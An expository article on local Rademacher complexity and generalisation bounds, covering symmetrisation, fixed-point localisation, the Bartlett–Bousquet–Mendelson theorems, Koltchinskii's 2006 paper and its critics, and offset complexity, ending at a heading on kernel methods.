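# Local Rademacher complexity and the effective hypothesis space of trained neural networks

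## Measuring the complexity of a set of hypotheses

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of prediction rules fitted to examples. Its central problem is how much a rule's performance differs between the data used to fit it and new data. The usual way to bound that difference is to measure the complexity of the whole set of rules the method could have produced. Rademacher complexity, which entered learning theory around 2000, measures how well the functions in a set can match random noise. Local Rademacher complexity considers only the functions near a good one, and gives much sharper guarantees for many classical methods. Neither version works well for modern neural networks, because a large network can represent such a wide range of functions that a guarantee covering all of them is nearly useless. Researchers have therefore tried to measure only the network's effective hypothesis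 space, which is the set of functions that training has a real chance of producing.

### Risk, and choosing after looking

An example z = (x, y) consists of an input x and its correct output y. We assume that the n training examples are drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. A hypothesis h maps an input to a prediction, and a loss function measures the prediction's error. The loss might be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, or the squared difference between the predicted and correct numbers. The risk of h, L(h), is its expected loss on a new example. We can't observe the risk, but we can observe the empirical risk Lₙ(h), which is the average loss of h on the n training examples.

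The hypothesis class H is the set of all functions the learning method could output. Empirical risk minimisation chooses the member ĥ of H with the lowest empirical risk. The generalisation gap of ĥ is L(ĥ) − Lₙ(ĥ), the expected loss minus the training loss. Its excess risk is L(ĥ) − L(h₀), where h₀ is the best hypothesis in the class. A hypothesis can have a small generalisation gap and a large excess risk. For example, a rule that always answers "yes" has almost no generalisation gap but may be wrong half the time.

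The definition of "best" varies between papers. *Local Rademacher complexities and oracle inequalities in risk minimization* (Koltchinskii, 2006) compares ĥ with the best member of the class, as above, whereas *Deep learning* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021) compares it with the best function of any kind. The difference in risk between these two benchmarks is the approximation error, which arises because the class is limited. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds an optimisation error for training that does not reach the lowest empirical risk.

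For a single hypothesis fixed before the data arrive, the training loss is a good guide. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent bounded quantities, applies to any loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(h) ≤ Lₙ(h) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence the last term is 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points of error.

This guarantee does not carry over to ĥ. Each hypothesis has a small set of unlucky samples on which it looks much better than it is, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of drawing one of them for a single fixed hypothesis. But a learner who picks the lowest training loss tends to pick a hypothesis for which the sample at hand is unlucky. Suppose 1,000 rules label ten examples by independent coin flips, so that every rule has a true error rate of one half. The chance that at least one rule labels all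 ten correctly is still about 62%, and the learner would then choose such a rule.

A union bound easily fixes this problem when there are finitely many hypotheses. It adds up the failure probabilities of all K hypotheses, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(K/δ). For 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, the margin grows from 0.012 to 0.022. Van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, describes an extra term of order log K as typical when controlling many events at once. For a class with infinitely many members, such as all settings of a network's weights, the sum is infinite and the union bound is useless.

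Uniform convergence is the general form of the repair. It is a guarantee that training and expected loss are close for every hypothesis in the class at the same time, and it rests on an inequality that Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, rightly call trivial:

L(ĥ) ≤ Lₙ(ĥ) + sup [L(h) − Lₙ(h)],

where the supremum, essentially the largest value, runs over all h in H. Since ĥ is somewhere in H, its gap cannot exceed the largest gap in H, however the learner chose it. Excess risk follows in one more line. The minimiser ĥ has training loss no higher than h₀, so

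L(ĥ) − L(h₀) ≤ [L(ĥ) − Lₙ(ĥ)] + [Lₙ(h₀) − L(h₀)].

The supremum bounds the first bracket. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the second, because h₀ does not depend on the sample.

Uniform convergence is sufficient for learning. It is also necessary for binary classification if the learner must succeed on every distribution, but it is not necessary in general. Ebtekar and colleagues list constructions in multiclass classification and high-dimensional linear regression where learning succeeds even though uniform convergence fails.

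### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Vapnik and Chervonenkis gave the oldest bound on the supremum by counting labellings. A class of two-label classifiers shatters a set of points if it contains a classifier for every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. Straight-line boundaries in the plane have VC dimension 3 because they can produce all eight labellings of three points in a triangle, but not all sixteen labellings of any four points. The resulting guarantee is that the gap is at most a constant times √(d/n). *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) starts from this guarantee.

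VC dimension takes no account of the distribution of the data, so it has to cover the worst one. In 2001 Koltchinskii, in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, argued that penalties based on it often overestimate the true deviation and lead to prohibitively large sample sizes. The replacement came from probability theory. Let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability one half. For a set F of functions, the Rademacher complexity is

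Rad(F) = E sup (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(zᵢ),

with the supremum over f in F and the average E over both the signs and the sample. Averaging over the signs alone, with the sample held fixed, gives the empirical Rademacher complexity. This is the form in Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher Complexities*. Bartlett and Mendelson's 2002 definition has 2/n in place of 1/n and an absolute value around the sum, so constants shift from paper to paper.

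The sum measures the correlation between a function's values and random noise. For classifiers with values +1 and −1, the Rademacher complexity can be computed by replacing the true labels with coin flips and finding the classifier that makes the fewest errors on them. It equals 1 minus twice that classifier's error rate, averaged over the coin flips. Koltchinskii similarly showed that computing the penalty amounts to minimising empirical risk on a randomly relabelled sample, and a 2017 experiment applied this idea to neural networks.

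The complexity can be computed by hand for three points and two functions, f equal to +1 everywhere and g equal to −1 everywhere. The eight sign patterns fall into four groups.

| Plus signs in the pattern | Patterns | Sum for f | Sum for g | Larger sum, divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1 | −3 | 3 | 1 |

Each group contributes 1 to the sum, so the average over the eight patterns is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/8 = 1/2. Without g, the complexity is 0, because a single function's correlation with noise averages to zero. If g instead disagrees with f on only the third point, the complexity is 1/3. A class containing all eight labellings has complexity 1, because each pattern exactly matches one of its members.

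Rademacher complexity therefore depends on how much the functions in a class differ from one another. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that adding the same fixed function to every member of a class leaves its complexity unchanged, however complicated that function is. The measure captures only the size of the class and does not favour simple functions over complicated ones. In their linear example, the weight vectors lie within distance B of some centre and the inputs have length at most 1. The complexity is then at most B/√n, regardless of the number of weights. With B = 10 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.1.

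Another advantage of Rademacher complexity is that one can, in principle, estimate it from the data. Bartlett and Mendelson proved that a single sample and a single draw of the signs give an accurate estimate when n is large. However, computing the supremum requires optimising over the whole class, which is hard for interesting classes.

### From noise-fitting to a bound on the gap

It is not obvious that fitting noise should have anything to do with the generalisation gap. The link is an argument called symmetrisation. Let F be the set of losses, one function z ↦ ℓ(h, z) for each h in H, with values between 0 and 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

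L(h) ≤ Lₙ(h) + 2 Rad(F) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

The proof starts with the last term. Changing one training example moves each empirical risk by at most 1/n, so it also moves the supremum of L(h) − Lₙ(h) by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to functions with this kind of stability, then shows that the supremum is within √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) of its average. The rest of the proof bounds that average.

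Next, imagine a second sample z′₁, …, z′ₙ from the same distribution, which nobody has to collect. The risk L(h) equals the expected average loss on this "ghost" sample. Substituting it puts an expectation inside the supremum, and moving the expectation outside can only increase the result, because one may then choose a different h for each ghost sample. The average gap is therefore at most

E sup (1/n) Σ [ℓ(h, z′ᵢ) − ℓ(h, zᵢ)].

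Multiplying the i-th difference by −1 has the same effect as exchanging zᵢ and z′ᵢ. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) explains that this exchange does not change the expectation, because both points have the same distribution. The expectation is therefore the same for every pattern of signs, and so also for the average over random signs. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) includes this symmetrisation step as a theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

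Finally, we split the signed sum into its ghost half and its training half. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, and −σᵢ has the same distribution as σᵢ, so each half contributes one Rad(F) to the bound, which gives the factor of two.

For two-label classifiers scored as right or wrong, the set of losses has half the complexity of the set of classifiers, so the middle term becomes Rad(H). For the two constant functions and 10,000 examples, this term is about 0.008 and the whole margin is about 0.020. A union bound over the same two functions gives a smaller margin, 0.014. Rademacher complexity is more useful for infinite classes, where the union bound gives no guarantee.

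The four steps mostly don't loosen the bound by much. Koltchinskii records a matching inequality in the other direction, called desymmetrisation, by which the expected largest absolute deviation is at least half the Rademacher complexity of the class after each function's mean is subtracted. Up to constants and a term of order 1/√n, a large Rademacher complexity therefore means that some hypothesis in the class has training and expected loss far apart. So when such a bound is useless for neural networks, a better proof of the same uniform statement over the same class will not make it useful.

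### The 1/√n barrier

The Rademacher complexity of a class is at least that of any two functions in it. For the constant functions +1 and −1 on n points, the complexity is the average of |σ₁ + … + σₙ| divided by n, where the σᵢ are random signs. The signs mostly cancel, leaving a sum of order √n, and Khinchin's inequality puts the complexity between 1/√(2n) and 1/√n. Any class containing both constants therefore has complexity at least 1/√(2n). *Permutational Rademacher Complexity* (2015) contains the same calculation for the constants 1 and 0.

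The same argument applies to any two functions. If their root-mean-square difference on the sample is D, the empirical complexity of any class containing both is at least D/(2√(2n)). A bound of order 1/n would therefore require every pair of functions in the class to be within about 1/√n of each other, but any class worth searching contains both good and terrible predictors, which differ by more than that. The confidence term is also of order 1/√n, so it too rules out a bound of order 1/n.

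Bartlett and colleagues described this shortcoming of whole-class averages in 2005. A sensible algorithm will probably pick a function with small error, but the measure also includes all the other functions in the class. Local Rademacher complexity considers only functions near the best one, which reduces D and therefore the lower bound.

At n = 10,000, the slow rate 1/√n is 0.01 and the fast rate 1/n is 0.0001. Reducing excess risk to 0.001 takes a million examples at the slow rate and a thousand at the fast one if the constants in front are both 1, which they seldom are. Van der Laan gives the example of linear prediction with p candidate inputs of which only s matter, where under standard conditions the excess risk is of order s·log(p/δ)/n for unit noise. With s = 10, p = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this is roughly 0.01 at n = 10,000, which is still ten times smaller than its square root, 0.1,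 the corresponding slow-rate value. Rates between 1/√n and 1/n are also called fast. In the regression problems that Jiao and colleagues review, the squared error falls as n to the power −2β/(2β + k), up to logarithmic factors, where β is the smoothness of the target and k the number of inputs. For β = 2 and a single input, the exponent is −0.8.

### Neural networks and interpolation

A neural network is a function built in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the size of the largest layer between input and output. Even a modest network of depth 3 and width 1,000, applied to images of 28 by 28 pixels, has 1,787,001 parameters by the count in Jiao and colleagues, which includes the constant offsets in each layer.

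Gradient descent is the standard way to set a network's weights. It starts from random weights, computes the direction in which the empirical risk falls fastest, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. In practice, each step usually estimates the direction from a small random batch of examples, which is called stochastic gradient descent. The empirical risk is not a convex function of the weights, so classical optimisation theory does not guarantee that this method will find a minimum.

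Training usually finds weights that minimise the training loss when the network is overparameterised, meaning that it has enough parameters to fit its training set exactly, whatever the labels. Fitting the training data with zero error is called interpolation. Every interpolating network has zero training loss, so the training loss can't distinguish good ones from bad ones, and the generalisation gap equals the expected loss. Empirical risk minimisation doesn't determine which weights are chosen, because many weight settings reach zero training loss and they can disagree completely on new inputs. The weights that training finds depend on the starting point and the steps taken.

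In their 2021 survey, Bartlett and colleagues describe the surprising finding that networks trained to fit noisy data almost perfectly, with no explicit control of complexity, often predict very well. By the measures above, the networks' hypothesis class is as complex as the set of all eight labellings in the three-point example. Training must somehow keep the networks away from most of that class. Koltchinskii had raised a similar possibility in 2001 about boosting, which builds a classifier in successive rounds and also seemed to avoid overfitting. Koltchinskii suggested that the right complexity for such a method might depend on the data and on the functions the iterations actually produce, which make up only a small part of the huge class that contains them.

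## Local Rademacher complexity, 2000 to 2006

For many classical methods, a bound can exclude most of the hypothesis class without analyzing the algorithm's steps. The learner probably chooses a rule with low error, so the bound can cover only such rules. This narrows the set of rules the learner is likely to choose from, and one can repeat the step until the set stops shrinking.

The gain depends on variance. The average of n independent values of a function f typically differs from its expectation by about √(Var f/n). On 10,000 examples, the training error of a fixed classifier typically differs from its true error by about 0.005 if the true error is 50%, and by about 0.0003 if it is 0.1%. So good functions are easier to estimate than bad ones, provided they also have low variance.

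Below, Pf is the expected value of f on a new example and Pₙf is its average over the n training examples. The function f may be the loss of one hypothesis or the difference between the losses of two.

### Earlier versions of the method

In 2000, Koltchinskii and Panchenko turned this idea into a procedure in *Rademacher processes and bounding the risk of function learning*. They assumed that the labels contain no noise and the class contains the true function. The learner picks any function that fits the sample perfectly, so that function's risk equals its generalisation gap. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so a radius of r₀ = 1 covers the whole class. If r₁ is the largest gap in the class, the chosen function has risk at most r₁. If r₂ is the largest gap among functions with risk at most r₁, the chosen function has risk at most r₂, and so on.

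These radii depend on the unknown distribution, so Koltchinskii and Panchenko replaced each one with a Rademacher average over the functions with small training loss, plus correction terms. The number of rounds needed grows only like log₂ log₂(1/ε), where ε is the smallest radius of interest, and four rounds are enough for ε = 0.001. For a class with VC dimension V, the final bound is of order V·log n/n, which is the best possible rate up to the logarithm. But the method requires a function with zero risk, which noisy problems seldom have.

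In their 2005 paper, Bartlett and colleagues reviewed attempts to remove the requirement for a perfect function. Bousquet, Koltchinskii and Panchenko no longer needed one, but they still considered only functions with small loss. If the best classifier is wrong 10% of the time, a set of such functions must have a radius of at least 0.1 to include it, however many examples there are.

In *Complexity regularization via localized random penalties* (2004), Lugosi and Wegkamp chose the radius relative to the smallest training loss in the class. They needed the Rademacher average at only one scale, but they set that scale using the shatter coefficients of the whole class, which count the labellings the class can produce on the sample. Bartlett and colleagues also point out that the local set included functions with up to 16 times the smallest training loss. If the smallest training error is 5%,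 that set includes classifiers that are wrong on up to 80% of the sample.

For each function f, Massart studied the loss of f minus the loss of f*, the function in the class with the lowest risk. This approach handles noise and gives the best possible rates in many problems, but its complexity measure depends on the unknown distribution, so it cannot be computed from a sample. Mendelson's similar analysis covered only noise-free targets and required advance knowledge of the class, such as how fast its covering numbers (the number of small balls needed to cover it) grow as the balls shrink. Bartlett and colleagues combined the loss differences of Massart and Mendelson with the data-based local averages of the other methods.

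### The variance condition

The local Rademacher average at radius r is the Rademacher complexity of the functions f in F with T(f) ≤ r. Here T(f) is an upper bound on the variance of f, and the usual choice is T(f) = Pf². The theory requires a constant B such that every f in F satisfies

Var[f] ≤ T(f) ≤ B·Pf.

This is the variance condition, which forces functions with a small mean to have a small variance. Any function with values between 0 and 1 satisfies it with B = 1, because f² ≤ f.

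For differences in loss, whether the condition holds depends on the problem. Ohn and Kim work it out in *Toward fast rates*, a tutorial on the method, for squared loss when outputs and predictions lie between −1 and 1. The loss of f minus the loss of f* equals (f* − f)(2y − f − f*). The second factor is at most 4 in size, so the square of the difference is at most 16(f − f*)². If f* is the true regression function, the average output for each input, then the excess risk of f equals P(f − f*)², and the condition holds with B = 16.

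The condition can fail even for a finite class. In *Rejoinder*, a reply to published comments on the 2006 paper, Koltchinskii (2006) constructs N functions whose values are essentially independent coin flips. One function has a mean lower than the others by δ = ¼√(log N/n), which is 0.0066 for N = 1,000 and n = 10,000. The difference between any two functions has variance of about one half, no matter how small δ is. Among the 999 slightly worse functions, at least one usually has a lower sample mean than the best function. The excess risk of the empirical minimiser is then of order √(log N/n), and a sharper proof cannot improve this rate.

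Weaker versions of the condition give rates between 1/√n and 1/n. If the variance is at most a constant times (Pf)^κ, with κ between 0 and 1, Ohn and Kim show that the variance-dependent part of the bound has order n^(−1/(2 − κ)), up to logarithms. This is 1/n for κ = 1 and n^(−2/3) for κ = 1/2, and it approaches 1/√n as κ approaches 0. In classification, Mammen and Tsybakov had shown that the exponent depends on how often an input's two labels are almost equally likely.

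### Sub-root functions and the fixed point

Let ψ(r) be an upper bound on B times the local Rademacher average at radius r. Bartlett and colleagues call ψ sub-root if it is non-negative and non-decreasing, and ψ(r)/√r is non-increasing. Every sub-root function except the constant 0 has exactly one positive fixed point r*, where ψ(r*) = r*. The bound ψ(r) is larger than r below r* and smaller than r above it, so the restricted set can shrink only to radius r*.

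Local averages are not always sub-root, but replacing F with its star-hull around zero makes them so. The star-hull contains every function αf with f in F and α between 0 and 1. Suppose some function in the star-hull has the highest correlation with the random signs among those within radius r₂. Multiplying it by √(r₁/r₂) brings it within a smaller radius r₁, because T scales with the square of the function, and multiplies its correlation with the signs by the same factor. The local average at r₁ is therefore at least √(r₁/r₂) times the local average at r₂, which is the sub-root property. According to Bartlett and colleagues, the extra functions increase the size of the class only moderately.

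Linear regression with d coefficients gives a simple example. Rescale the d input features so that they are uncorrelated and each has mean square 1. A function at mean squared distance r from f* then has coefficients at distance √r from those of f*. Its extra correlation with the random signs is at most √r times the length of a vector that lists the signs' correlation with each feature. Each entry of that vector has mean square 1/n, so the typical length is √(d/n). With B = 1, we can take

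ψ(r) = √(dr/n).

The fixed point is r* = d/n. For d = 100 and n = 10,000, the fixed point is 0.01. The complexity bound for the whole class, at r = 1, is 0.1.

Repeatedly applying ψ(r) = √(r·r*) moves the radius from its starting value toward r* = 0.01. Each round replaces the current radius r with the geometric mean of r and 0.01.

| Round | Radius |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.0316 |
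| 3 | 0.0178 |
| 4 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0115 |
| 6 | 0.0107 |

Lemma 6.1 of the 2005 paper shows that, for every sub-root function and any starting radius r₀ ≥ r*, the radius after N rounds lies between r* and r* times (r₀/r*) to the power 2^(−N). Each round therefore reduces the ratio of the radius to r* to at most its square root. The linear example is the slowest case the lemma allows, and it still takes only six rounds to come within 10% of r* and nine to come within 1%. Every radius in the sequence is at least r*, so stopping at any round gives a valid upper bound. The fixed point r* is small here because ψ shrinks along with r. For a class that can fit any labels, the fixed point stays large.

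### Theorem 3.3 and its proof

Theorem 3.3 is the central result of the 2005 paper. Let the functions in F take values between a and b and satisfy the variance condition. Let ψ be a sub-root function with fixed point r*, and let ψ(r) be at least B times the local Rademacher average for every r ≥ r*. Then for any K > 1 and x > 0, with probability at least 1 − e^(−x), every f in F satisfies

Pf ≤ (K/(K − 1))·Pₙf + c₁K·r*/B + x(11(b − a) + c₂BK)/n,

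with c₁ = 704 and c₂ = 26. If ψ also bounds the local average of the star-hull, and T(αf) ≤ α²T(f), the constants fall to c₁ = 6 and c₂ = 5.

The whole-class bound in the previous section had a factor of 1 in front of the training loss and a complexity term of at least order 1/√n. Theorem 3.3 has a much smaller complexity term, but its factor on the training loss, K/(K − 1), is larger than 1. This factor is 2 when K = 2. Increasing K to 11 reduces it to 1.1 but makes the complexity term 11c₁r*/B.

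The proof replaces McDiarmid's inequality with Talagrand's, which takes variance into account. Suppose that every function in a class has variance at most r. Then for any α > 0, with probability at least 1 − e^(−x),

sup (Pf − Pₙf) ≤ 2(1 + α)·Rad(F) + √(2rx/n) + (b − a)(1/3 + 1/α)·x/n.

For r = 0.01, x = 3 and n = 10,000, the square-root term is 0.0024, compared with 0.012 for the corresponding term in the McDiarmid bound. Applying the inequality directly to the whole class would give no improvement, because some of its functions have large variance.

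Bartlett and colleagues solve this by reweighting the functions. They fix a radius r, leave each function with T(f) ≤ r unchanged, and divide every other function by the smallest power of 4 that is at least T(f)/r. Dividing a function by a constant divides its variance by the square of that constant, so all the reweighted functions have variance at most r. Talagrand's inequality then applies to all of them at once with the small variance bound r.

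The next step, peeling, bounds the Rademacher average of the reweighted class. It cuts the original class into shells by variance. Shell j, counting from zero, holds the functions with T(f) between 4^j·r and 4^(j+1)·r. By the sub-root property, the complexity of this shell is at most 2^(j+1)·ψ(r)/B. Reweighting divides its functions by at least 4^j, so it contributes at most 2·2^(−j)·ψ(r)/B. The shells together contribute at most 4ψ(r)/B, and the functions with T(f) at most r add at most ψ(r)/B. The reweighted class, which includes a version of every function in F, therefore has complexity at most 5ψ(r)/B.

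For r ≥ r*, the sub-root property also gives ψ(r) ≤ √(r·r*). The largest gap V in the reweighted class is then at most A√r + C, where A is of order √r* + √(x/n) and C is of order x/n. This bound grows more slowly than r, so V ≤ r/(4BK) at a large enough radius r. The smallest such radius is of order r* + x/n.

Undoing the weights produces the factor K/(K − 1). If T(f) > r, multiplying the reweighted gap of f by its weight gives Pf − Pₙf ≤ 4T(f)·V/r, which is at most T(f)/(BK). The variance condition bounds this by Pf/K, so Pf ≤ Pₙf + Pf/K, which rearranges to Pf ≤ (K/(K − 1))·Pₙf. If T(f) ≤ r, the correction is at most r/(4BK).

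The star-hull version of the proof is shorter. It multiplies each function with T(f) > r by r/T(f), which places the function inside the part of the star-hull within radius r. This removes the need for a sum over shells, so the constant drops from 704 to 6.

For two-valued functions with VC dimension d, the theorem gives a complexity term of order d·log(n/d)/n. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, this is 0.046 before constants, compared with 0.1 for √(d/n). The relative advantage of the local term grows with n, since it falls almost like 1/n while √(d/n) falls like 1/√n.

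### A version computed from the data

Theorem 3.3 uses averages over the unknown distribution. For functions with values between −1 and 1 and T(f) = Pf², Theorem 4.1 replaces these averages with quantities computed from the sample. The theorem uses the empirical Rademacher complexity and replaces the condition Pf² ≤ r with Pₙf² ≤ 2r. Doubling the radius is enough because, once r exceeds a multiple of the local complexity, it is probably true that every function with Pf² ≤ r also has Pₙf² ≤ 2r.

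The resulting function is 2·max(10, B) times the empirical local average of the star-hull, plus a term of order x/n. If r̂* is its fixed point, then with probability at least 1 − 3e^(−x), the bound of Theorem 3.3 holds with r̂* in place of r* and the smaller constants. Theorem 4.2 shows that when r* is not too small compared with x/n, r̂* is probably between r* and a constant times r*, where the constant is 3,969 for B ≤ 10. The bound computed from the data therefore has the same rate as the one that requires knowing the distribution, though it may be thousands of times larger.

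Computing the local Rademacher average is about as hard as computing the average over the whole class. For classifiers, Bartlett and colleagues reduce this to minimising a weighted sum of classification errors on partly random labels, repeated for many draws of the signs. Kernel methods are easier, because the local average can be bounded by a formula in the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix.

### When the best loss is above zero

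The most direct application takes F to be the set of losses. A loss between 0 and 1 always satisfies the variance condition, so this version requires no assumption about noise. Theorem 5.2 gives the result for the minimiser of the training loss. If L* is the lowest risk in the class, the risk of the minimiser is probably at most

L* + c(√(L*·r*) + r*)

for some constant c. When L* = 0, the excess risk is of order r*, as in Koltchinskii and Panchenko's noise-free problem. When L* = 0.1 and r* = 0.01, the square root is 0.032, three times as large as r*. With a hundred times as much data, r* in the linear example would fall to 0.0001, but the square root would fall only to 0.0032. For any fixed L* above zero, the excess risk bound therefore has the slow rate.

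In a noisy problem, even good functions do not have small losses. Two classifiers might each be wrong on 10% of inputs but disagree on only 1%. The loss of each then has variance 0.09, but the difference between their losses is zero except on that 1%, so its variance is at most 0.01. Most of the noise affects both classifiers equally, so it cancels when their losses are subtracted.

Corollary 5.3 uses this cancellation by centring the local set on f*. It requires the loss to change by at most L times the change in the prediction. It also requires P(f − f*)² to be at most B times the excess risk of f, so a function with nearly optimal risk must be close to f*. Squared loss satisfies both conditions with L = 2 and B = 1 when the class is convex and predictions are always within 1 of the outputs. Without convexity, two functions far apart could both minimize the risk, which would violate the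 second condition.

The corollary applies Theorem 3.3 to the differences in loss. The minimiser of the training loss has a training loss no higher than that of f*, so its Pₙf term is zero or negative, and the factor K/(K − 1) does no harm. With probability at least 1 − e^(−x), the excess risk is at most

705·r*/B + (11L + 27B)·x/n.

This has the fast rate even when L* is large. In the linear example it is of order d/n, whereas Theorem 5.2 gives at best √(L*·d/n) for large n.

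Nobody knows f*, so Theorem 5.4 centres the local set on the empirical minimiser instead. Under the same conditions, the minimiser and f* are probably close, both on the sample and on new data. By the triangle inequality, a ball around f* therefore fits inside a larger ball around the minimiser. The theorem requires a convex class of functions with values between −1 and 1, and it bounds the excess risk by 705·r̂*/B plus the same term in x/n. Unlike the set Lugosi and Wegkamp used, the ball around the minimiser shrinks to radius zero as n grows, because its radius does not include a multiple of the training loss.

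### Koltchinskii's 2006 paper and its critics

Koltchinskii developed a more general theory in a 2006 paper, which the *Annals of Statistics* published with six discussions and a reply. The paper starts from the δ-minimal set, which contains every function with excess risk at most δ. It measures the largest distance D(δ) between two functions in this set, and the expected largest deviation φₙ(δ) between the true and sample averages of their difference. Talagrand's inequality combines the two into

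U(δ) = C(φₙ(δ) + D(δ)·√(t/n) + t/n),

where C is a constant and t sets the confidence level. If the minimiser lies in the δ-minimal set, it probably has excess risk at most U(δ). Repeating this from δ = 1 leads to the fixed point of U.

Koltchinskii's general bound does not assume a variance condition, which would make D(δ) shrink with δ. If several functions that are far apart all have the lowest risk, D(δ) stays large and the bound is not tight. Koltchinskii found a sharper definition for this case, but reported in the reply that it had no version computable from data.

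Koltchinskii also wanted to choose among classes of different sizes. One method is to take the minimiser from each class, add a complexity penalty to its training loss, and pick the one with the smallest total. The reply includes a short proof for nested classes, based on an observation by Bartlett. If δₖ bounds the excess risk within class k and grows with k, a penalty of 4δₖ gives a risk within 9δₖ of the best risk in class k, for every k at once, so the learner does nearly as well as someone who knew which class to use.

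Bartlett and Mendelson (2006), in *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"*, showed that the fixed point can badly overestimate the risk. They constructed a class that satisfies the variance condition with B = 2 and has a fixed point of 1/4 at every large n, although its empirical minimiser has a mean of only about 1/n. The fixed point is this large because, for every sample, the class contains a function with mean 1/4 and sample average 0. That function is not the empirical minimiser, because others have lower sample averages.

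Bartlett and Mendelson gave a sharper analysis that locates the minimiser directly. Let ξ(r) be the expected largest gap among functions with mean exactly r. The lowest sample average at that level is then about r − ξ(r), so the minimiser lands near the level where ξ(r) − r is greatest. But no bound computed from function values on the sample can match this analysis in general. They described two classes that look identical on every finite sample, but the minimiser has a mean of order 1/n in one and a constant mean in the other. Koltchinskii doubted whether the effect occurs in real learning problems, but the example shows that a large local complexity does not prove that a method generalises badly.

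Blanchard and Massart (2006), in their own *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"*, raised a more practical objection. They compared complexity penalties with hold-out selection, which trains candidates on part of the data and picks the one with the lowest loss on the rest. A proof of about a page, using only a variance-based inequality for single functions and a union bound, shows that hold-out adapts to the unknown noise level. Penalties should in theory do better because they use the whole sample for training, but the constants in their bounds are far larger than the factor of about two that hold-out loses by splitting the sample. Blanchard and Massart concluded that the field had "a beautiful, yet not very useful, theory", though they admitted that this was something of a caricature.

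The linear example supports their complaint. Corollary 5.3 bounds the excess risk by 705 × 0.01, or 7.05, even though the loss never exceeds 1. Bartlett and colleagues remark that some extra effort could probably reduce the constant from 705 to about 7, which would give a bound of 0.07. That change would also reduce the number of examples needed for the local bound to fall below twice the whole-class complexity from 12.4 million to 1,225.

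The version of the bound computed from data is much looser. With L = 2 and B = 1, Theorem 5.4 multiplies the local average by 80 and the squared radius by about 2,826. If the local average follows √(dr/n), the bound falls below 1 only at about 1.3 trillion examples. By contrast, a held-out set of 10,000 examples bounds the risk of one trained predictor to within 0.012.

In his reply, Koltchinskii accepted that the constants made penalties useless in practice but expected the constants to improve. He also argued that cross-validation can pick a good model but doesn't show how performance depends on the structure of the class, whereas local complexity does. Local complexity becomes d/n for a linear model with d dimensions, V/n for a class with VC dimension V, and V/(nh) in classification, where h measures how far the labels are from a coin flip. With V = 100, n = 10,000 and a more likely label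 that always has probability at least 75%, h is 0.5 and the value is 0.02. This defence is convincing for rates, because the theorems show how much the risk should fall when the sample doubles or the noise decreases, even though they seldom give a usable number for one trained model.

### Offset complexity and recent work

In 2015 Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan proposed a way to localise without choosing a radius. Their *Learning with Square Loss* (2015) defines the offset Rademacher complexity of a set G as

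E sup (1/n) Σ [2σᵢg(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)²],

with the supremum over g in G. The functions g typically represent differences between predictors. The first term rewards correlation with the random signs, as before, and the second subtracts the squared size of g. A function far from the centre can correlate more strongly with noise, but it also pays a larger penalty.

In the linear example, a function at distance s from the centre gains about 2s·√(d/n) from the signs and loses s². The difference is largest at s = √(d/n), where it equals d/n. This matches the fixed point r*, but finding it requires no sequence of shrinking sets.

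For N functions, the offset complexity is at most 2·ln N/n. For a fixed g, the exponential of half the sum in the definition has an average over the signs of at most 1, because the average of e^(σu) is at most e^(u²/2) for any number u. The sum of these exponentials over all N functions is therefore at most N on average. Taking logarithms and dividing by n/2 gives the bound. For N = 1,000 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.0014, while the usual bound on the ordinary Rademacher complexity of N functions with values between −1 and 1 is √(2·ln N/n), or 0.037.

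Koltchinskii's coin-flip example shows that picking a single candidate function can't always achieve the rate log N/n. Tsybakov had argued in the 2006 discussion for weighted mixtures of the candidates, which can achieve that rate under squared loss and similar convex losses.

Researchers still use both approaches. Van der Laan's 2026 guide organises proofs of fast rates into three steps. The first compares the training losses of the minimiser and the best function, the second bounds deviations locally, and the third solves for the fixed point, which van der Laan calls the critical radius. The guide recovers known rates for smooth functions and functions of bounded variation. It also extends the method to losses that contain quantities estimated from data, which are common in causal inference.

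Jiao and colleagues use a relative of offset complexity in their 2026 review of deep learning theory. They bound the largest value of L(h) + L* − 2Lₙ(h) over a class of networks, where L* is now the lowest risk of any predictor. For a fixed network, the expected value is minus its excess risk, so a network with high excess risk can raise the bound only if its error on the sample is well below its true risk. Their fast rates for regression apply to classes of networks of limited size and assume that training finds the exact minimiser. For networks with more parameters than examples, they limit the size of the weights instead.

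## Local complexity of kernel methods and early-stopped gradient descent

Kernel methods are the main case in which local complexity describes the functions an optimiser reaches. The local Rademacher average has a simple formula in terms of the kernel's eigenvalues, and gradient descent stopped at the right time stays inside the set of functions the formula covers. Very wide neural networks can behave like kernel methods during training, so some of these results carry over to them.

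### Kernels and Gram matrices

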